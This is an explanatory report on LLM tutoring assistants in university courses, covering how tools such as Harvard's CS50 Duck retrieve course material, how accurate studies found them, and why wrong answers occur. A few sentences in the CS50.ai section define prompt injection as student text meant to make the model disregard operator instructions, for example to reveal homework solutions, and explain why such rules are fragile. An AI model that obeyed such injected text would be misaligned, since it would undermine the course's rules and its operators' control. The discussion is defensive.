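# LLM Tutoring Assistants in University Courses: Accuracy, Prompt Injection and the Cost of Use

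## What is a course assistant, and how does it produce an answer?

A course assistant is a chatbot that a university or an instructor sets up to answer students' questions about one course. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text and produces an answer piece by piece from the text it receives. Universities began offering course assistants in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and now use them in subjects as different as calculus, English composition and visual effects. Much of the published evidence still comes from computing courses, where instructors could often build the tools themselves.

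The best-documented assistant belongs to CS50, Harvard University's introductory computer science course. Students know it as the CS50 Duck, after programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a rubber duck. According to *Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024), students can type a question on the Duck's website, much as in ChatGPT, or highlight a few lines in their code editor and ask what the code does. The Duck replies in plain English, and if the question concerns a homework problem, it should give a hint and not the solution. A row of hearts on the screen shows how many more questions the student may ask for now.

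### Why courses built their own

ChatGPT already existed when the Harvard team started work in the summer of 2023, but CS50's documentation for the Duck calls ChatGPT "all too helpful" and too willing to give outright answers. Using ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or Gemini to suggest or complete answers is academic dishonesty unless the student's course explicitly allows it. Students may use the Duck because the team has given it guardrails, which are instructions, filters or checks that keep an assistant within the course's rules.

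The ban matters as much as the guardrails, because an assistant that withholds a solution does little good if the student can ask ChatGPT instead. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that University of Maryland researchers noted that students in their trial had access to other AI tools.

A general chatbot's training text also lacks this term's slides and deadlines, and it may be out of date or thin on a specialist subject. O'Regan and Kokaram (2026), in *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, built an assistant for a master's course at Trinity College Dublin that covers video compression and visual effects. They concluded that a custom assistant is most useful where it can draw on specialist material that general tools do not have. For privacy, they also wanted students to stay anonymous and conversations to remain on the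 university's approved cloud service, whose terms prohibit training models on customers' data.

Courses are also short of staff. CS50 has about 500 students on campus and more than five million registrants online, many of whom will never speak to an instructor. The Harvard team said it aimed to approximate one teacher per student. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in a single Calculus I course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, posted nearly 700 questions in the three weeks before their exam.

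### One question's path through CS50.ai

CS50.ai is the web application behind the Duck. It sits between the student and the model, which in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4 running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The model receives only the text that CS50.ai sends it, so almost everything that makes the Duck specific to CS50 happens in the application.

*CS50 Educator Workshop* (Malan, Liu and Zhao, 2025) uses the question "What is flask?" to show other instructors how this works. Flask is a Python library for building web applications. When a student posts the question on the course's online forum, the Duck's software first checks that the post is a question, that no staff member wrote it, and that it falls into a category the Duck may answer. The post then goes to CS50.ai, which removes any information that could identify the student and screens for prompt injection. Prompt injection is text written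 to make the model disregard its operator's instructions, for example so that it gives away a homework solution.

Next, CS50.ai assembles the text for the model, starting with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator sends ahead of each student's question. The Duck's system prompt includes instructions to act as a friendly teaching assistant who is also a rubber duck, to keep to CS50 and computer science, and to "not provide full answers to problem sets". The student's question follows, inserted into a template of fixed instructions. The team keeps one pair of system prompt and template for general questions, another for explaining code, and another for comments on coding style.

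A few sentences in the system prompt can greatly change how the assistant behaves. For April Fools' Day, the team rewrote them so that the Duck presented itself as a member of Rick Astley's band and worked "Never Gonna Give You Up" into the end of its replies. This flexibility also makes the rules fragile, because the operator's instructions and the student's question both reach the model as text. Labels mark which is which, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will follow the operator's text over the student's, and prompt injection exploits this weakness.

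An LLM continues a text with words that fit what came before, without checking them against the facts. It can therefore produce hallucinations, which are fluent, confident statements that are false or have no basis in the model's sources. To make hallucinations less likely, CS50.ai uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant passages of course material and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

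In advance, the team cut the English captions of CS50's lectures into 30-second segments and used a second OpenAI model to turn each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The team stored the embeddings in a database. When a question arrives, CS50.ai computes its embedding and searches the database for the segments with the nearest embeddings.

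Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the search works. Suppose "What is flask?" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a caption that introduces Flask has (0.8, 0.3), and a caption about sorting a list has (0.1, 0.9). The distance from the question to the Flask caption is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, and the distance to the sorting caption is √(0.8² + 0.7²), or about 1.06. The search therefore ranks the Flask caption first. Because texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, a student who asked about "that lightweight way to make websites in Python" could find the same caption without using the word "Flask".

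In the workshop's example, the search returns a passage from a little over five minutes into a lecture. It starts and ends mid-sentence, but in it the lecturer explains that Flask is a popular third-party Python library that makes web applications easier to write. CS50.ai pastes the passage below the student's question and introduces it as useful information. The model receives the passage as ordinary text, not as embeddings. A course can add a new lecture by adding its captions to the database, without retraining the model.

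In the 2023 design, this lookup served questions from the course forum. Liu and colleagues' description suggests that a student who asked the same question in the private chat got an answer based only on GPT-4's training and the course's standing instructions. The database also held lecture captions, which are a good source for questions about Flask but a poor one for homework deadlines.

CS50.ai then sends the full prompt to GPT-4, which writes its reply one token at a time. A token is the unit of text these models process, about three quarters of an English word, and providers usually charge by the token. The finished reply appears in the forum thread under the Duck's name.

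Students often ask follow-up questions in a private chat. The model keeps no memory between calls, so CS50.ai stores the conversation and resends all of it each time. The first call contains two messages, the system prompt and the question. The second adds the first reply and the new question, making four. Each later call also adds two, so the *n*th call contains 2*n* messages. In a conversation of ten questions, the last call contains 20 messages and all ten calls contain 110 in total. Long conversations therefore cost more per question than short ones, and some courses limit how much is resent. Trinity's assistant resends only the ten most recent exchanges.

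Follow-up questions also make the lookup harder. *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Kweon, Nam and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a programming course at KAIST, a South Korean university. A student asks "When is Project 1 due?" and then "What is the task about?" The second question does not mention Project 1, so its embedding may lead the search to the wrong documents. To avoid this, the KAIST assistant first has the model condense the conversation into a search phrase, such as "Project 1 task contents", and then searches with that phrase.

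Other choices vary from course to course. The KAIST team split its slides, code files and lecture transcripts into chunks of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 256 tokens to preserve context at the boundaries. A semester's 59 items produced 1,502 chunks, and the system retrieved the five best matches for each question. Retrieving more would have improved accuracy somewhat but made answers slower and more expensive. The Trinity system retrieved ten passages using both embeddings and keyword search, and its prompt required the model to cite the slide or page it had used so that students could check. Both teams also included the current date and time in the prompt, because without them a model cannot work out what "last week's quiz" refers to.

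EPFL did not need the search, because its course website attaches a discussion space to every paragraph and exercise of the lecture notes, so a question's location already shows which passage it concerns. The team fine-tuned a small model, meaning they trained it further, on 2,588 past exchanges between students and staff. Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to answer the way the instructor does, but it requires a large archive of good answers, which few courses have.

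### Private chat, forum bot and course website

Students most often use a course assistant through a private chat, where they get an answer within seconds and no member of staff checks it first. The assistants at KAIST and Trinity worked this way. Some computing courses build an assistant into the tools students already use. CS50 has one in its code editor, and the University of California, Berkeley, put its 61A Bot into the program that checks students' homework.

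On a forum the whole class can read the answer, and staff can correct it. CS50 staff can endorse, amend or delete anything the Duck posts there, using buttons in the forum software. The instructor at EPFL can likewise endorse, add to or delete a post. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2024) describes a stricter system at the University of Auckland, where the bot writes only drafts and students see nothing until the instructor has reviewed the text. The instructor can ask for up to five related forum posts and five pieces of course material, pick the useful ones and have the bot write from those, which is RAG with a person choosing the passages. Students don't get an instant reply, but the Auckland team thought this acceptable because nobody expects one on a forum. The instructor could also publish a reply anonymously, as if another student had written it. The class knew that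 a bot was present, but not which posts it had written.

The remaining form is a tool inside the learning management system (LMS), the website where a university hosts course pages, assignments and quizzes. Maryland's Virtual Study Assistant is one example. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that instructors choose which course materials the tool may use and whether it instructs directly or tutors. Instructors can also see what kinds of questions students ask and adjust their teaching. The forms overlap. An LMS tool is often a private chat on the course page, and the Duck has been available on a website, in an editor and on a forum at the same time.

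### From Jill Watson to 2026

Course assistants are older than LLMs. In 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) opened an online master's course on artificial intelligence, and its hundreds of students posted thousands of forum messages, more than the staff could handle. To help, the course began using a forum bot named Jill Watson in 2016, which Goel (2020) describes in *AI-Powered Learning*. The bot stored questions and answers from earlier semesters, sorted each new question into a category, retrieved the matching answer and posted it only if its confidence exceeded 97%. Building it took about 1,500 hours, and in 2017 it covered only about a fifth of the questions students asked. A 2019 version worked from the class syllabus, and a companion program cut the building time to under 25 hours. The LLM version, which Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024) describe in *Jill Watson*,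 needs no training for a new course because it retrieves passages from documents the instructor supplies. Georgia Tech began using it in autumn 2023. That same autumn CS50 gave the Duck to its whole campus class, after trying it on about 70 summer students. Maiti and Goel (2024), in *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant*, studied the LLM version of Jill Watson in three courses the next spring, one of them at a two-year community college.

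| Institution and course | Date | Model | Students | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS50 | Autumn 2023 | GPT-4 | About 500 on campus, thousands online | Private chat, code editor, forum bot | Liu and colleagues |
| Georgia Tech, Knowledge-Based AI | Spring 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 223 | Private chat in LMS | Maiti and Goel |
| Georgia Tech, Cognitive Science | Spring 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | Private chat in LMS | Maiti and Goel |
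| Wiregrass Georgia Technical College, English | Spring 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 | Private chat in LMS | Maiti and Goel |
| Auckland, object-oriented programming | By late 2024 | GPT-4 | A large second-year class | Forum drafts for the instructor | Qiao and colleagues |
| KAIST, introductory AI programming | Autumn 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 477 | Private web chat | Kweon and colleagues |
| Trinity College Dublin, Motion Picture Engineering | Spring 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 43 | Private web chat with a link from the LMS | O'Regan and Kokaram |
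| Harvard, CS50 and its online courses | By 2025 | GPT-4o | 317,000 users since launch | Private chat, code editor, forum bot | Malan and colleagues |
| EPFL, Calculus I | Autumn 2025 | Small fine-tuned model | 400 or more | Forum bot | Barghorn and colleagues |
| Maryland, courses in several disciplines | Autumn 2025 | GPT-4o | 2,379 in a trial, with and without access | Tool in LMS | Liu and colleagues |

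OpenAI has since released far stronger models than the four GPT versions in the table, so the results from these courses describe only the models used, as they were at the time.

Building an assistant has become much easier too. On Playlab, a website where teachers make chatbots without programming, 87 people working in higher education built 214 chatbots. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) draws on 17,407 messages exchanged with these bots between February 2025 and July 2026. Many assistants that teachers build never reach a class. Of the 217 teacher-configured chatbots in *EduWild* (2026), 35 were used by their intended users. Most of those 35 had at least one reference file, and their instructions were typically about 500 words long. Only eight were configured to avoid generating answers, which was Harvard's reason for building the Duck.

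Course assistants have also expanded beyond answering questions. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 7,200 students from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and let instructors design what they thought their classes needed. Twenty-five classes got a tool for finding materials and keeping track of course logistics, 19 got a Socratic coach that questions students, and 18 got a tutor for practice, exam preparation and feedback. In eight classes, students role-played interviews with simulated people or organisations. The average class combined three such functions.

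CS50 still runs the Duck, and in February 2026 *Teaching with AI* (Liu, Malan and colleagues, 2026) offered other educators a three-hour tutorial on building a similar bot with embedding-based search. At the University of Maryland, the campus-wide release remains on hold. The provost told Palmer in October 2026 that the autumn trial had raised questions the university could not yet answer. Individual instructors can still add the tool to their courses, and the university's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* page advises them to treat it as a structured supplement to the course materials, office hours and contact with staff.

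## How often are the answers right?

Most answers from course assistants are right. In studies since 2023, people judged about 2% to 23% of them wrong or unsatisfactory. The range is partly due to some studies using stronger models, but the questions and the strictness of the marking also varied a great deal between courses.

### CS50's forum answers in 2023

In summer 2023 the Duck, then running on GPT-4, posted 64 answers on CS50's forum. Liu and colleagues asked a senior staff member from outside the development team to review them. The reviewer judged 22 of the 25 curriculum answers (88%) and 30 of the 39 administrative ones (77%) to be correct. The team had expected the administrative answers to be less accurate because the syllabus had changed since GPT-4's training.

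That explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to show that there was a difference to explain. A 95% interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. One common version, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share *p* and the number of answers *n*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

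For the curricular answers, *p* is 0.88 and *n* is 25, which gives 0.829 ± 0.129, or about 70 to 96%. The administrative answers give 0.745 ± 0.128, or about 62 to 87%. A true accuracy of 80% would be consistent with both ranges.

Overlapping intervals alone do not show whether accuracy differs between the two kinds of question. Observed accuracy was 11 percentage points higher for curricular answers, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −10 to 28 points. If the Duck were equally accurate on both kinds of question, samples of this size would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The safest summary is that one reviewer found 52 of 64 answers (81%) correct.

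The Harvard team also compared its 88% with other researchers' finding that ChatGPT answered 48% of software engineering questions correctly. The two studies used different questions and different judges, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the course's prompts and lecture captions helped.

In autumn 2023 the Duck posted 180 forum answers, and staff endorsed 70 of them, or 39%. This is an endorsement rate rather than an accuracy rate, because a busy teaching assistant can read a correct answer and move on without endorsing it. If staff endorsed only correct answers, accuracy could be anywhere from 39% to 100%.

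The questions had probably changed too. Students asked an average of 1.1 forum questions each in the summer but 0.28 in the autumn, when the whole class could use the Duck in a private chat. Liu and colleagues, who had only begun to study the autumn data, conjectured that students took their easier questions to the chat and brought the forum only those that the Duck had failed to answer.

Neither figure covers the private chat, where students seem to have asked most of their questions. The Duck's accuracy may have been different in the chat, because it apparently looked up lecture captions only for forum posts.

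### Larger samples from other courses

*CodeAid* (2024) has a much larger sample. It describes a programming assistant of the same name, used in a second-year C course with more than 700 students at a large North American university. Two researchers judged 1,749 randomly chosen responses and found 79% technically correct, counting even minor inaccuracies as errors. They first excluded questions that were unrelated to the course or excessively long, and cases where the system failed, so students' experience was probably somewhat worse.

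The researchers judged 86% of the correct responses helpful. The other correct responses did not address the question, were repetitive or went beyond the course. Only 68% of all responses were both correct and helpful.

Halfway through the semester, the team switched CodeAid from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model to GPT-3.5 Turbo and rewrote the prompts. The share of correct answers rose from 74% to 87%, but the students' questions had also changed. A feature for fixing broken code, which was right only 63% of the time, fell from 27% of uses to 13%. General questions, which CodeAid answered correctly 91% of the time, rose from 34% to 52%. If each feature had kept its average accuracy for the semester, this shift would have raised the overall rate from about 76% to 82%. By that rough estimate, the new model and prompts account for about half of the improvement.

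The lowest error rate comes from an assistant built on GPT-4 at the Colorado School of Mines. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, sampled 200 conversations from each of three computer science courses in spring 2024. Annotators marked 92.33% of responses correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful or off topic, and 2.17% erroneous (13 of 600, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.7%). Nearly half of the errors were computational. In one, the assistant calculated 1.4657 × 10⁻³⁸, almost twice the correct answer of 7.9552 × 10⁻³⁹.

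The comparable figures are 92% for the HiTA assistant and 68% for CodeAid, since both count only responses that were correct and helpful. The HiTA assistant used GPT-4, a much stronger model than either of CodeAid's, which probably explains much of the gap. However, four of the paper's five authors list HiTA AI, the company behind the assistant, as an affiliation, and they do not identify the annotators in their description of the method. More than half of the conversations also took place in a homework mode that gives hints, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong than full answers do.

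At Georgia Tech, Taneja and colleagues tested the LLM version of Jill Watson, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 150 questions. Four students wrote the questions from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts of a course on artificial intelligence. They deliberately included some that the material could not answer, for which the right response was "I don't know". Human markers compared each response with a prepared answer and passed 76.7% of the responses.

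OpenAI's Assistants service, which answers questions from uploaded files, gave passing answers to only 31.3% of the questions with the same model. The 45-point gap between it and Jill Watson therefore came from how each system prepared the documents, searched them and instructed the model. Most of Jill Watson's 35 failed answers were confusing or irrelevant. The markers considered two of them potentially harmful to a student, compared with 17 from the Assistants service.

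Measured accuracy can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the system. The pre-LLM Jill Watson passed on only 26.0% of the same 150 questions, yet Goel reported in 2020 that it could handle 95% of valid questions and that 92% of its answers were right. The older bot answered questions about course logistics, while the new test also covered course content.

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam that 70 students took in Munich in January 2024. GPT-4 had the correct solutions to work from, but 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (6.99%) contained at least one error. One author read all the feedback, and a second checked the pieces that the first had flagged. They counted as an error anything that might mislead or confuse a student in a first statistics course, but the count excludes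 any errors the first reader missed.

The error rate averaged 7%, but it depended on whether the student had answered correctly. Errors appeared in 2.6% of the feedback on correct answers and 11.1% of the feedback on incorrect ones. The students who most needed an explanation were therefore about four times as likely to receive feedback containing an error.

The errors were also concentrated in certain exercises. Thirteen of the 38 exercises had no errors, while two had more than 30 each and together accounted for over a third of the total. In one of those two, the exam had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 kept using figures from earlier exercises and gave wrong quartiles in 34 pieces of feedback. One more or one fewer exercise of that kind could have noticeably changed the exam's error rate. Including more exercises would therefore have made the 7% a more reliable guide to other exams,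 but including more students would not have helped much.

### Compared with human teachers

Human teaching assistants (TAs) also make mistakes, so an LLM assistant's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. In *Large Language Models for Education*, Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a graduate biological chemistry course at the University of Pennsylvania. Their assistant, ChemTAsk, ran on GPT-4 Turbo, retrieved passages from lectures and research papers, and answered students by email in spring 2024.

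After the semester, the team chose 50 of the students' questions. Five current and former graduate students with TA experience each answered ten of them, with 30 minutes per question. Fourteen graders who had passed a graduate course in the subject then scored the answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which came from ChemTAsk. Three graders scored each answer.

ChemTAsk averaged 4.7 for correctness and the TAs 4.5. For understanding what the student was asking, ChemTAsk averaged 4.5 and the TAs 4.2. Both differences were small but statistically significant. The TAs were more precise and fitted their answers better to what the class had covered. When a student asked about extracellular sensors, ChemTAsk retrieved an unhelpful document and explained unrelated concepts, while the TA answered properly. However, one TA could not write a reasonable answer to a long final exam question within the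 30 minutes. In the journal version, which calls the assistant TAsk, Perez, Shimogawa and Chang (2026) also report that it did better on overall correctness and that the TAs were better at tailoring answers to the course.

GPT-4 Turbo's heavy formatting made its answers easy to recognise, which weakened the blinding. The graders also agreed with one another less about ChemTAsk's answers than about the TAs'. Perez and colleagues thought that some graders might have rewarded the polished look and others might have marked down anything that seemed to come from an AI. Either bias could have affected the comparison, since the gap was only 0.2 points. The result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly as accurate as a TA on these questions, but it is weak evidence that it was better.

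Newer models have a clearer lead in an introductory Python course. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) used 170 questions that students had asked online in 2023–24, 134 of which educators had answered at the time. An expert then wrote a reference answer to every question, and an LLM judge scored the educators' and models' answers from 0 to 5 by how many of the expert's teaching points they covered.

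One student, for example, called a function to convert angles from degrees to radians but never stored the results. The student needed to learn that the converted values must be stored in a variable, and an answer that only corrected the formula further down would not explain this.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335, compared with 2.925 for the educators. When Gemini 3 Flash was run with minimal reasoning, 18% of its answers were poor (scoring below 3), compared with 35% of the educators' answers and 41% of those from the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash. Almost all the current models tested from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic beat the educators, with GPT-5 mini the exception. Gemma-27B, a 2024 model that a university can run on its own computers, averaged 1.82.

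The comparison was not entirely even. The educators were working under time pressure during the semester, and a short reply that solves the student's problem can omit points that an expert with more time would include. Their average also covers 134 questions, while the models' covers all 170. The test shows that Gemini 3 Flash can write a fuller answer than a busy educator usually does, but it does not measure how often either group's answers contained a false statement, because an answer can cover every teaching point and still include an error.

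### Who does the marking

The Python study's results depend as much on the judge as on the models it scored. To check the judge, the team had an expert score 100 LLM-written answers. The judge gave the same score as the expert 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. Averaging over 170 questions cancels out much of the random disagreement, but it cannot remove a consistent preference for, say, longer explanations. The team also used the same 100 answers to tune the judge's instructions, which tends to make agreement look better than it would on new answers. None of the 100 came from an educator, so the team could not tell from this check whether the judge treated human answers differently.

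*EduMod-LLM* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley study, used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to grade language models' answers to 1,000 questions from a data science course. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 4.65 out of 5 for factuality. The grading instructions described DeepSeek-V3 as a "kind grader" and told it to choose the higher score when unsure between two.

This instruction makes the scores look generous, but they are still useful. Two experienced TAs marked 180 answers, and the grader, DeepSeek-V3, gave the same factuality score as the TAs close to 90% of the time. On a set of 20 questions, the TAs agreed with each other on factuality 85% of the time, after discussing their first round of marks. The grader was therefore about as consistent with the TAs as they were with each other. Every model had the same lenient grader, so the instruction casts more doubt on the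 claim that answers were nearly perfect than on the models' ranking. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.999 out of 3 on style, so its style scores barely distinguish good answers from better ones.

Another concern is that TAs produced the reference answers by editing drafts from an earlier LLM assistant. Answers that resembled that assistant's work may have had an advantage, and errors that the TAs missed could have become part of the standard.

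An error rate also cannot be calculated from an average score. GPT-4.1's average of 4.65 could mean that 35% of its answers had a flaw that lost them one point, or that about 9% were badly wrong and lost four points, with the rest flawless in either case.

| Source | Model | Date | Judge | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Harvard | GPT-4 | Summer 2023 | One senior staff member | 64 | 81% correct |
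| *CodeAid* | code-davinci-002, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | Published 2024 | Two researchers | 1,749 | 79% correct, 68% correct and helpful |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4, with solutions supplied | January 2024 | Two of the authors | 2,389 | 93% without an error |
| Liu and colleagues, Colorado | GPT-4 | Spring 2024 | Annotators, not identified | 600 | 92% correct and helpful |
| Perez and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Spring 2024 | 14 blinded graders | 50 | 4.7 out of 5 for correctness |
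| Taneja and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Published 2024 | Human markers with prepared answers | 150 | 77% passed |
| Mittal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Published 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | 4.65 out of 5 for factuality |
| Van Mullem and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Published 2026 | LLM judge with an expert's answers | 170 | 3.34 out of 5 for teaching points |

Expert marking is the best measure of whether an assistant's answers are right, but experts disagree and miss mistakes. The two researchers who marked CodeAid's responses agreed 87% of the time on whether a response was correct, so a difference of a few percentage points between two courses could come from the markers alone. At Pennsylvania, the person who monitored ChemTAsk's 233 live exchanges noticed some irrelevant answers but no obvious factual errors. Graders who later scored 50 of the answers closely found mistakes, most of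 them subtle.

The choice of questions can also change an expert's verdict. ChemTAsk averaged 4.7 out of 5 on questions students had asked, but it got only 27 of 40 multiple-choice questions right on a test the same team wrote about the course's topics and current research.

Staff endorsements take no extra work to collect and come from people who know the course, but CS50's don't measure accuracy. The endorsement button was optional and recorded only approval, so an answer without an endorsement could be wrong, or correct but unread. Endorsements would work as an accuracy measure if staff had to mark every answer as right or wrong.

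Student ratings are the easiest to gather in bulk, but students are rating explanations of things they do not yet understand. CodeAid asked students to rate every response out of five, so the ratings can be compared with the researchers' marks. The two only partly matched. The features for explaining code and answering general questions were at least 91% correct and earned the highest ratings, 4.17 and 4.04, while the feature for fixing code was the least accurate and had the lowest rating, 2.67. But the feature for helping students write code was 92% correct and averaged only 3.29, almost the same as the feature for questions about a student's own code, which was 66% correct.

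Ratings also did not reflect CodeAid's improvement. After the mid-semester update, correctness rose by 13 points overall, but the average ratings of four of the five features changed by no more than 0.13, and the rating for fixing code fell from 2.88 to 2.38. The later assignments were more complex, which may have lowered the ratings. Students may also have wanted finished code, which CodeAid was designed not to provide.

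Students elsewhere rated the answers more favorably than experts did. In Munich, 93% of surveyed students who took the mock exam found the feedback useful. Presumably, some of them had received a wrong explanation without noticing. At Pennsylvania, students generally thought that ChemTAsk's answers were correct, but Perez and colleagues concluded that students could not always spot the mistakes. Students can also be harsher than graders. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), 138 of 226 cybersecurity students rated an AI tutor worse than human TAs at clearing up confusion. This result does not contradict the blinded marking in Pennsylvania, because a tutor can be accurate and still leave a student confused.

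Of these methods, only grading by a model can cheaply re-mark hundreds of answers every time a course changes its prompt or model, so it is well suited to choosing between versions. To find out how often students receive a false answer, a course still needs people to read a random sample and count the errors.

### At 20,000 questions a day

In late 2023 CS50.ai typically received 15,000 to 20,000 prompts a day. At 20,000 prompts, the Colorado sample's 2.17% error rate would mean 434 wrong answers a day, Munich's 7% about 1,400, and CodeAid's 21% about 4,200. These rates come from other courses, the first two with GPT-4 and the third with older models, so the totals illustrate the scale and are not estimates of the Duck's errors.

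A student's risk of getting a wrong answer also grows with the number of prompts. CS50.ai's users sent an average of 15 prompts each per day. If errors occur at random at a rate *e*, the chance of at least one wrong answer among 15 is 1 − (1 − *e*)¹⁵, which is 28% for an error rate of 2.17% and 66% for 7%. Munich's results suggest that errors are not random, so a student working on an awkward exercise might receive several while another student receives none.

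Staff could not check all 20,000 answers a day, since at one minute each this would take 333 hours, or more than 40 eight-hour shifts. Checking a random 200 each day would take a little over three hours and, at a 2.17% error rate, would find about four mistakes. Over a few weeks, this would give the course a good estimate of the error rate, but about 430 other wrong answers would go uncorrected each day.

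Errors are easier to handle when they cluster. If two exercises cause more than a third of them, as in Munich, staff who find the pattern can warn the whole class or correct the material behind it. Better models will lower the error rate, but even an assistant that was wrong once in a thousand answers would give 20 wrong answers a day at this scale.

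## Why do wrong answers reach students, and what reduces them?

A wrong deadline and a wrong derivative look much the same in a chat window, but they usually have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with the other. An up-to-date syllabus can correct the deadline, but it will not help when the model has all the facts it needs and still reasons badly.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors are invented details. Herklotz and colleagues found birds and fishes in GPT-4's feedback on a Munich statistics exam question that had a table of dog and cat owners. GPT-4 had the correct solutions, so missing information cannot explain the mistake. More likely, it added birds and fishes because they were plausible words in a passage about pets. In Colorado, Liu and colleagues saw their assistant misinterpret a formula and calculate a wrong result from it.

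Stronger models still get things wrong. *EduWild* used an LLM judge to check 900 conversations that students and other intended users held with teacher-made chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. The judge found incorrect content in 91 of them (10.1%), although 91% of the chatbots had at least one reference file. The 10.1% is a share of conversations, so the error rate per answer was probably lower.

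Stale training data cause a different kind of error, mostly in answers about deadlines and course rules. Recursion works the same way every year, and many textbooks and web pages explain it. A course's rule on late work may appear on a single page that changes every term, and a model can't work out the current version from general principles. Suppose a course allowed three late days until 2022 and has allowed none since. A model that learned mostly from the older pages will probably say three, and a student who relies on that answer and hands in homework two days late will get no credit. The Harvard team attributed the Duck's lower score on administrative questions to stale knowledge.

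Answers about dates and rules also have to be exactly right. *SyllabusQA* (Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan, 2024) notes that "The final exam will be on Dec 15" closely resembles a correct answer giving December 14. A student who relies on the wrong date misses the exam, whereas an explanation of recursion with a small error may still teach something.

One way to reduce wrong answers is to send the model current facts with every question. KAIST's system prompt, which Kweon and colleagues published, contained a week-by-week course schedule. *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that CS50's system prompt also corrects outdated answers. Someone has to edit such a prompt whenever a date changes.

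Retrieval can also supply current facts, but the search may return the wrong passage or nothing useful. *EduGuard* (2026), which describes a programming tutor, examined 110 errors from two sets of student questions. The most common failure was incomplete retrieval, where the course material lacked enough detail about a specific error message or assignment. In other cases, students wrote programming terms in Bangla spelled with Latin letters, and the search did not match them to the English course notes.

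Retrieving the wrong passage can do more harm than retrieving none. Most syllabi have a section on exams, so a question about one course's final may retrieve another course's rules. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) tested an assistant on material that did not contain the answer and found that it gave unsupported answers more often as it received more of that material. At KAIST, retrieving more passages improved accuracy somewhat. The two results are compatible because extra passages help if the right one is ranked slightly lower, but only distract the model if there is no right one to find.

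Even when the search finds the right passage, the answer can still be wrong if the course material is poorly written. In one biology syllabus from *SyllabusQA*, a higher final exam score replaces a midterm score, but this is "only true if you take both". "Both" could mean both midterms, or the midterm and the final. A student who skipped the first midterm and did badly on the second could replace the low score only under the latter reading.

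Course materials can just as easily contradict each other. If an instructor announces in class that a project is now due on 21 March, the lecture transcript has the new date and the syllabus still has 14 March. Both passages match a question about the deadline, and similarity of meaning does not show which is newer. KAIST's team put the lecture's date and title at the top of every chunk, which gives the model a clue. A course also cannot rely on the model's own knowledge to overrule a bad passage. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tampered with retrieved passages in a test that instructed the model to answer only from them, and accuracy fell because the model followed them.

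The assistant may also misunderstand the question. One question in *SyllabusQA* asks which material a student would miss by being away at the start of the course. The right answer is the cell, including its organization and membranes, because the syllabus lists topics in order and gives each about a week. An assistant that took this for a question about attendance could state the attendance policy correctly without telling the student what to read. Liu and colleagues at Harvard reported a few cases where CS50's tools misunderstood a question and gave incorrect advice.

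### Why students miss them

Human teachers often say when they are unsure, but the Harvard team noted that AI tends to keep the same authoritative tone when it is wrong. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students catch invented references, which they can look up, but miss flawed reasoning in subjects they do not know well, where they most need help.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built an introductory statistics chatbot that made specific mistakes by design and tested it with 177 college students and adult learners. Participants had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, with a small cash bonus for using the button. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News (2025), in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*.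 Those who encountered errors averaged 25 to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

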